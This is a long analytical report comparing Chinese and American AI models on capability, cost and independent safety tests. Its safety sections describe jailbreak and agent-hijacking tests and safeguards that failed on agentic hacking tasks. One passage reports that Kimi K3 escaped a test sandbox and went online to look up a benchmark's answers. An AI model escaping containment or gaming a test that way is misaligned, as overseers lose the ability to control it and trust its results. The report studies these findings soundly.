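| AIME 2025 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 7.5¢ | 18.0¢ |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 27,000 | 16,000 | 8.1¢ | 19.2¢ |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 | 83.1 | 36,000 | 18,000 | 10.8¢ | 21.6¢ |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 18,000 | 13,000 | 5.4¢ | 15.6¢ |
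| GPQA-Diamond | 87.6 | 91.9 | 14,000 | 8,000 | 4.2¢ | 9.6¢ |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 31.5 | 38.4 | 24,000 | 13,000 | 7.2¢ | 15.6¢ |

Gemini cost two to three times as much per problem as K2.5, but it scored higher on every test except AIME. The saving from using K2.5 is smaller when many of the answers users pay for are wrong. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, each correct answer cost about 23 cents with K2.5 and 41 cents with Gemini, or 1.8 times as much.

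DeepSeek V3.2 was a cheaper choice for buyers who cared mainly about price. It scored 93.1 on AIME, using 16,000 tokens per problem, which cost less than a cent. K2.5 scored 3 points higher but cost about eleven times as much.

The claim that K2.5 runs at "a fraction of the cost" holds against the American models, though the fraction was larger than list prices suggest. The claim of equal performance does not hold in general. Of the three benchmarks Moonshot named, K2.5 led on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and trailed on SWE-Bench Verified, and its position on BrowseComp depended on how it managed its context. Its best BrowseComp score came from the agent swarm, and Moonshot did not publish what the swarm cost to run.

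Qwen3-Max-Thinking had a smaller price advantage, which could disappear for long inputs. Alibaba charged $1.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The prices doubled above that length, and above 128,000 tokens they rose to $3 and $15, both higher than GPT-5.2's list prices. Agents reach such lengths quickly because they keep adding search results and files to their context. Alibaba also charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, so 20 searches would add 20 cents to the cost of a task, about the price of 33,000 output tokens at the lowest rate.

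### Newer scores and prices

K2.5 led on Humanity's Last Exam with tools for less than two weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| BrowseComp, single agent | 74.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

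These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the January ones. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 use up to three million tokens of context in total on Humanity's Last Exam, according to R&D World. It also had to lower two of the scores slightly after better detection of cheating found three more invalid answers on Humanity's Last Exam and three on BrowseComp, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. As a precaution against such cheating, Moonshot had blocked access to Hugging Face when it tested K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

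Moonshot's price advantage had narrowed by the summer. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that Artificial Analysis' tests cost $0.95 per task with Kimi K3 and $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 was still much more expensive at $2.75, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $0.47.

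## What independent tests found about capability

Outside testers agreed with Moonshot that Kimi K2.5 was the strongest open-weight model available in late January 2026. They also found that it trailed the best American models overall, by a margin that varied considerably between tests. They published far less about Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so a developer cannot choose one set-up for its own model and another for its rivals. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten tests that focus on economically useful work, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article on Zhipu's February release. K2.5 scored 47 in thinking mode, and GPT-5.2 scored 51 at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis puts the average for models comparable to K2.5 at 26.

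On launch day, Artificial Analysis ranked K2.5 first among open-weight models, with only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of it. K2.5 did especially well on GDPval-AA, which sets realistic office tasks such as preparing a presentation and lets the model browse the web and run commands. There it beat Gemini 3 Pro and trailed only OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its score of 1309 is an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

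win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis expected K2.5 to win 66% of comparisons with GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader. That corresponds to a lead of about 115 points.

The firm's results on images were less favorable than Moonshot's. K2.5 scored 75% on MMMU Pro, a test of visual reasoning, matching GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and falling slightly below Gemini 3 Pro. It was the first leading open-weight model to accept images. K2.5 was weaker on factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate, or how often it made up an answer when it should have declined to give one, was 64%, down from 74% for K2 Thinking.

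K2.5 led the open-weight models for about two weeks, until GLM-5 scored 50.

The clearest outside result for Qwen3-Max-Thinking is on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which an agent works with a user to solve technical support problems. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports a score of 98.2% for Qwen, the best at the time, and 98% for GLM-5. Several models score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish between them, and Qwen's result does not outweigh its weak scores on harder tool-use tests in Alibaba's own table.

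### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmarks differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not average scores. It fits a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. Each benchmark has two numbers of its own: the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope that measures how sharply scores rise around that point. In symbols:

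expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This lets a model get a rating without having taken every test. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the ECI to Artificial Analysis' index because Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand. By July 2026, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of that index. scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability.

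The table gives Epoch's estimates from May 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9–161.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 147.3–157.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.6 | 143.9–153.0 |
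| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 144.9 | 139.8–159.4 |

K2.5 is again the best of the Chinese models in the table, ahead of GLM-5 and 5.5 points below GPT-5.2. GPT-5 had passed K2.5's level on 7 August 2025, so on these figures K2.5 was at least 173 days behind. But the ranges overlap so much that the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The Qwen3-Max entry is the September version, before the reasoning upgrade, and its range is too wide to draw much from.

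Epoch also estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times higher. If both are roughly right, Moonshot got close to GPT-5's level with far less computation, though half a year later.

### Human votes and task lengths

On the website Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by Elo ratings calculated from these votes. The ratings reflect what people like, including style, and may miss errors that voters don't notice.

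The venture capitalist Tunguz compared the best open-weight and proprietary models on Arena from 2023 to 2026. Proprietary models began with a very large lead, but after DeepSeek R1 the two groups stayed close for nearly a year, until GPT-5.2 and later Claude Fable 5 pulled ahead. By this account, K2.5 arrived just as the gap was opening again. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, went straight to the top of Arena's web development ranking, in which developers compare two versions of the same page or app.

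METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. It finds out how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A one-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

The last Moonshot model before K2.5 for which METR published a time horizon was Kimi K2 Thinking. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the figure as 58 minutes, or 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The reader puts this on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months before K2 Thinking. But K2 Thinking had come second on Artificial Analysis's index.

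METR then revised its tasks and methods. The new data had no Chinese models, as a forum user, louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, noted in spring 2026, so there was no comparable estimate for K2.5. Using the old data, louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match their American rivals if users simply ran them more than once, which would still cost less. If a model solves a task with probability p, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

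1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. But a model that lacks a skill will usually fail the same task again, and someone still has to recognise which attempt worked.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests prominent Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. These are some of its results:

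| Test | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

K2 Thinking easily beat Opus 4 in mathematics and science but scored more than 10 points lower in programming. CAISI also found that K2 Thinking did worse than both American models on agentic hacking tasks.

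Moonshot had reported a score of 71.3% for K2 Thinking on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. That is 15 points more than CAISI measured, but GPT-5 also scored lower in CAISI's test, at 63.0% compared with a published 74.9%. CAISI attributes its generally low scores on this benchmark to differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. Most of K2 Thinking's drop therefore had nothing to do with Moonshot. The gap between the two models was still wider in CAISI's test, at 6.8 points, than in the published scores, at 3.6.

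CAISI's next comparison relevant to K2.5 was its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers the open-weight model that Zhipu released on 16 June. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old.

That conclusion rests on a chart of the best American and Chinese models over time. To build it, CAISI fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks. The method is similar to Epoch's but simpler. In it, each AI model has one ability level, each task has one difficulty level, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. A rise of 400 points on the chart multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would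 solve about 91% of them if it gained 400 points. CAISI then drew a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models, starting with OpenAI's o1.

K2.5 does not appear in the assessment's text or score tables, so its level can only be inferred. If the best open-weight model in June had just reached GPT-5.2's level, K2.5 was probably below that level in January. Epoch's estimates support this conclusion.

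CAISI's individual scores for GLM-5.2 are as informative as the chart:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
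| PortBench (programming) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI created the test and has not published it, so developers cannot have trained on it. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

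Two details of the set-up affect the comparison in opposite ways. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also tested the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure their full ability, whereas the public versions sometimes refuse.

### How to count a gap in months

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that Chinese models might be only months behind American ones. Nearly all estimates since then fit that remark, but they range from about six weeks to ten months.

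The usual method is to take the open-weight model's score and look up when a proprietary model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The gap at release was therefore:

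29 days in September + 31 in October + 4 in November = 64 days

By 3 December, when Raschka published the comparison, another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days although K3.1 Pro had not changed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in December with 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. If Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 400, K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, because the lag depends only on when a proprietary model first reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337.

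The calculation also covers only the past. Estimating how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model is harder. In July scaling01 extended the trend lines and projected that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. K3.1 Pro's result suggests a shorter wait, because by November it had matched Fable 5.1, the successor to a model that scaling01 rated about level with Mythos Preview. The two calculations use different indexes, though, so this is only a rough check on the forecast.

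### Why the estimates differ

Different tests can give very different estimates of how far behind a model is. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, while CAISI matches GLM-5.2 with the older GPT-5.2. Estimates for Kimi K3 vary even more.

| Model | Measure | Months behind | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
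| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall scale | about 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 1.5 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | about 5 | scaling01 |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Kimi K3 is strong at programming and agent work, which count heavily in Artificial Analysis' index, but weak on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Different starting dates also contribute, since scaling01 counted from K3's announcement on 16 July and Raschka from the publication of its weights later that month.

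The rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another can change the result just as much. Epoch found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores, recalculated the index, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. With the same data, the gap was six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher.

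Other estimates use trend lines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on METR's data. It finds that the best proprietary models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for proprietary models. The number of doublings between the two, multiplied by the time each takes, gives the gap:

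log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 0.8 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

A trend line smooths out lucky releases, but it can also hide a real change of pace.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch in October 2026, Barry estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability that the best proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is about twice Raschka's overall figure, but the two estimates cover different models and skills, so they don't show that Chinese developers are further behind in hacking than overall. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

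### Do public benchmarks flatter Chinese models?

The best evidence that public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones comes from *How far behind are open models*, which compares 17 benchmarks. Nine are public, so their questions may end up in a model's training data, and eight are at least partly private. The analysis sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first proprietary model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference.

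These numbers are not directly comparable with Raschka's. When a new model crosses several thresholds at once, the method counts all the gaps it closes, including old ones. K2.5 accounts for a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, although the analysts say in the comments that the model itself was not that far behind. But they applied the same method to both groups of benchmarks, so the method cannot explain why the private gap is almost twice as large.

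Training aimed at well-known tests probably explains much of the difference. Epoch considers this plausible, and CAISI's PortBench result fits it. Other causes are possible. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some proprietary developers have also had an advantage, such as OpenAI, which had access to part of FrontierMath. Public mathematics tests are also so easy for current models that they would show a small gap even if nobody had trained on them.

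These findings don't mean that the companies made up their scores. CAISI reproduced Zhipu's published results on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition before running its own tests. The models have also improved on work that is harder to prepare for, such as GDPval-AA's office tasks and the web pages that developers judge on Arena. Copying from American models may have contributed to this progress, but users get the same ability whatever its source.

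Researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb finds that it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. The newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* also argues that the gap has narrowed, from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The narrowing is clearest on an index made up largely of the programming and agent tasks that Chinese developers have concentrated on, so the gap may have narrowed on those tasks but not on all others.

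All these figures compare models that the public can use. Epoch and Raschka warn that American companies may reach a given level of capability well before they release a model with it, which would make the real gap between developers longer than any of these estimates. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch in April.

In January 2026, K2.5 was probably about six months behind the leading models. Epoch's scores imply a gap of nearly that much, and on ARC-AGI-2 K2.5 did worse than xAI's Grok 4, which was released more than six months earlier. K2.5 was closer to the leaders on office work. Hassabis was right to measure the gap in months, but Moonshot's own table made it look smaller than it was.

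## What independent safety tests found

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a published safety evaluation, which would measure what harm the model could help people do, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it behaves as its users intend. Moonshot's technical report compares K2.5 with American models on dozens of capability benchmarks. Moonshot may have run safety tests privately, but outsiders had no results to check.

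Alibaba's launch post for Qwen3-Max-Thinking has no safety results either. Alibaba Cloud lists three benchmarks under "Instruction Following & Alignment", which measure how well a model follows instructions, handles long conversations and gives answers that a judging model prefers. AI researchers often use "alignment" for a branch of safety work, but a model could do well on all three benchmarks and still help with a dangerous request.

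The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some outside evidence on Alibaba as a company. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine AI developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows six of the nine. Moonshot was not graded.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
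|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |

Alibaba had no published safety framework, a document that sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It did not answer the institute's survey, although Zhipu did. The reviewers credited Alibaba with better safety benchmark results than they had expected and with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also received failing grades overall. The grades describe company practices in mid-2026, so they are only indirect evidence about a model released in January.

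*Safety Dialogue Evaluation on SafeDialBench*, a page on the benchmark results site Wizwand, gives March 2026 scores for both January models on a test of safety in multi-turn conversations. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 61.3, DeepSeek V3.2 54.0, Kimi K2.5 49.9, MiniMax-M2.5 46.9 and GLM-5 34.0. If higher scores mean safer answers, as the order of the list suggests, Qwen was the safest of the five and K2.5 was in the middle. The site does not explain the scale, so the size of the gaps is hard to interpret.

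### The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5

The most direct evidence on K2.5 comes from *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, a preliminary study that outside researchers published in April 2026, about ten weeks after the release. It covers five risks:

- Weapons-related misuse: help with making weapons.
- Hacking: help with attacks on computer systems, or carrying them out as an agent.
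- Misaligned behaviour: actions that neither the user nor the developer intended.
- Political censorship: refusing or slanting answers on politically sensitive subjects.
- Bias: treating groups of people or points of view unequally.

The main finding is that K2.5 had dual-use ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused far fewer dangerous requests. Dual-use ability is knowledge or skill that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, such as biology that helps a student understand a disease but may also help someone spread it.

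K2.5 matched the leading proprietary models' knowledge of dangerous subjects but had weaker safeguards. The combination matters more than either finding alone, because an attacker gains little from a model that answers every question but knows little about the subject, and a knowledgeable model is harder to misuse if it reliably refuses.

K2.5 was probably about six months behind the leading models overall, but it was about level with Opus 4.5 on graduate-level science questions, so similar ability in the sciences relevant to weapons is plausible. Similar ability in hacking is more doubtful, because hacking was a weakness of Kimi K2 Thinking in CAISI's tests.

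Refusal counts measure danger only indirectly. Some models refuse legitimate questions from students, doctors and security staff, so a low refusal rate can be partly a benefit. When a model does answer a harmful question, the answer may be wrong or available in any library. Human uplift trials measure the risk more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute counts such trials among its indicators of good risk assessment, but they are slower and more expensive than running a set of prepared questions.

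The evaluation is preliminary, and its evidence that K2.5 had weaker safeguards than its rivals is stronger than its evidence of how much harm this could cause. Later government tests found a similar pattern in other Chinese models, so the result is less likely to be due to the researchers' choice of questions.

### Censorship and unintended behaviour

Results on political censorship can depend heavily on the language of the test. CAISI found K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot built K2 Thinking and K2.5 on the same underlying model, so K2.5 may well have the same pattern. An English-only test of such a model would miss most of the censorship, though most foreign users would encounter less of it than a Chinese-only test would suggest.

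Misaligned behaviour attracted more attention with Moonshot's next generation of models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and went online to look for a benchmark's answers. K3 is much more capable than K2.5, so the incident is not evidence that K2.5 would do the same. But nobody had made a dangerous request, so it does show that a refusal test covers only part of the risk.

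Developers seem to have made more progress on refusals than on this second problem. Concordia AI, which runs its own safety tests, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of 2026 while "loss-of-control safety" had stagnated. Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In August, Concordia AI reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

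### The safeguards of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 includes a detailed test of safeguards. CAISI also ran its security and safeguard tests on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the immediate successor to K2.5.

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, using the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

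GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when it worked as an agent. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task allowed up to 300 messages, and GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards react to openly malicious wording and do not fully prevent the model from helping with an attack when that wording is absent. Security staff do the same work to test their own systems, so a developer that blocked all of it would lose legitimate customers.

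GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Those models probably included Kimi K2.6, and if so, the Kimi series still had weak protection in this area after K2.5. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct.

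CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the public versions have, which can include classifiers (separate programs that watch for dangerous requests). It tested the Chinese models without added safeguards, as they would run on a user's own machines. Zhipu's online service might have refused more requests. But CAISI did not test versions with their built-in safeguards removed, so it treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the models.

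GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its users from agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and tries to make the agent carry them out. CAISI tried 31 public attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models, when CAISI's software kept adapting its attacks to each model.

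The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August on another evaluation of GLM-5.2, which also found the model much further behind in safety than in capability. CAISI itself described the safeguards and security results as "mixed", which fits the difference between the biology and hijacking results.

### The hacking ability of Kimi K3

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the strongest American models.

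The institutes used two tests. The first, the full ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to being able to run any code, the most serious outcome. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. Breaking through it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

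| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that the model used to run any code it liked (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American ExploitBench figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leaders. Still, it completed one network attack, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

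K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models again ran without their outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would face more obstacles using them than the table suggests.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-protected real one. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure a path to the end existed. The institutes also ran fewer tests than usual because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

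AISI also found that safeguards barely affected its tests of two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI still completed its tests.

These models were also cheap. At advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4-Pro's $0.28. Low prices help attackers try many targets and small companies check their own systems for the same flaws.

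### Risks and benefits of open weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards. This makes a safety evaluation before release more important for K2.5 than for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If Alibaba finds a problem, it can add a filter, block a customer or withdraw the model. Moonshot can do those things only on its own service, not for copies of K2.5 running elsewhere.

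An open-weight model's refusals protect mainly against people who use the model unmodified, whereas a proprietary model's refusals are part of a defence that the developer can monitor and repair. The dual-use ability that the April study measured is therefore a better guide to the long-term risk from K2.5 than the model's refusal rate.

Open weights also have safety benefits, such as allowing outside scrutiny. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, whereas K3's hosting limited what the two institutes could do before the weights came out. AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. Researchers who doubt the April findings can test the same version of K2.5 years from now, whereas results for a proprietary model may be impossible to repeat if the company retires it.

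Lasting access matters to ordinary users for similar reasons. A hospital, for example, can keep patient data on its own machines and rely on the model staying the same.

Some supporters also argue that criminals will get open-weight models regardless, so everyone else needs them for defence, a view described in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. In July, for example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter in favour of open weights, but Anthropic did not.

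The strength of this argument depends partly on timing. AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months in hacking gives defenders that long to prepare with the best proprietary models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The argument is also stronger for hacking than for weapons, because a company can fix a software flaw within days of finding it, whereas knowing how a disease spreads is not enough to produce a vaccine.

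The risk also depends on other developers' decisions as well as Moonshot's. Holding a model back does little to stop an attacker if another developer has already published an equally capable one. A developer has more influence over the risk when its new model would be the most capable one available.

### The change in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used this reasoning when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Constantin, it removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) linked the decision to wider concern that more autonomous AI would make hacking easier.

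Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws, for which it also trained a version without the cuts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it, as Moonshot had intended. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement that Moonshot would otherwise have made.

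This is probably because hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Removing more of its hacking ability might have made it worse at programming.

Leaving material out of training gives users less to unlock than teaching a model to refuse, which keeps the ability in the weights. It is not a permanent barrier, because users can train an open-weight model further. All four scores come from Moonshot, so they are weaker evidence than the government tests of K3.

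Zhipu had chosen a different precaution two months earlier. On 14 August it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay gives defenders a little more time but, unlike Moonshot's approach, doesn't reduce the model's hacking ability. Both measures were aimed at hacking, not at the weapons-related requests that K2.5 had been too willing to answer.

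## Usage records and Anthropic's allegation of copying

Programmers adopted Kimi K2.5 quickly, and in February 2026 it was briefly the most used model on OpenRouter. Moonshot's income rose in the same weeks. On 23 February Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. The accusation raised doubts about how much of the companies' progress was their own work.

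### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, publishes the number of tokens each one processes. The table combines figures from three news reports.

| Period | Kimi K2.5 | Main rival | K2.5's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, probably in early February | 856 billion | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 796 billion | 1 |
| February, to about the 26th | 4.02 trillion | MiniMax M2.5, 4.55 trillion | 2 |
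| Last week of February | over 600 billion | MiniMax M2.5, 1.7 trillion | 4 or lower |

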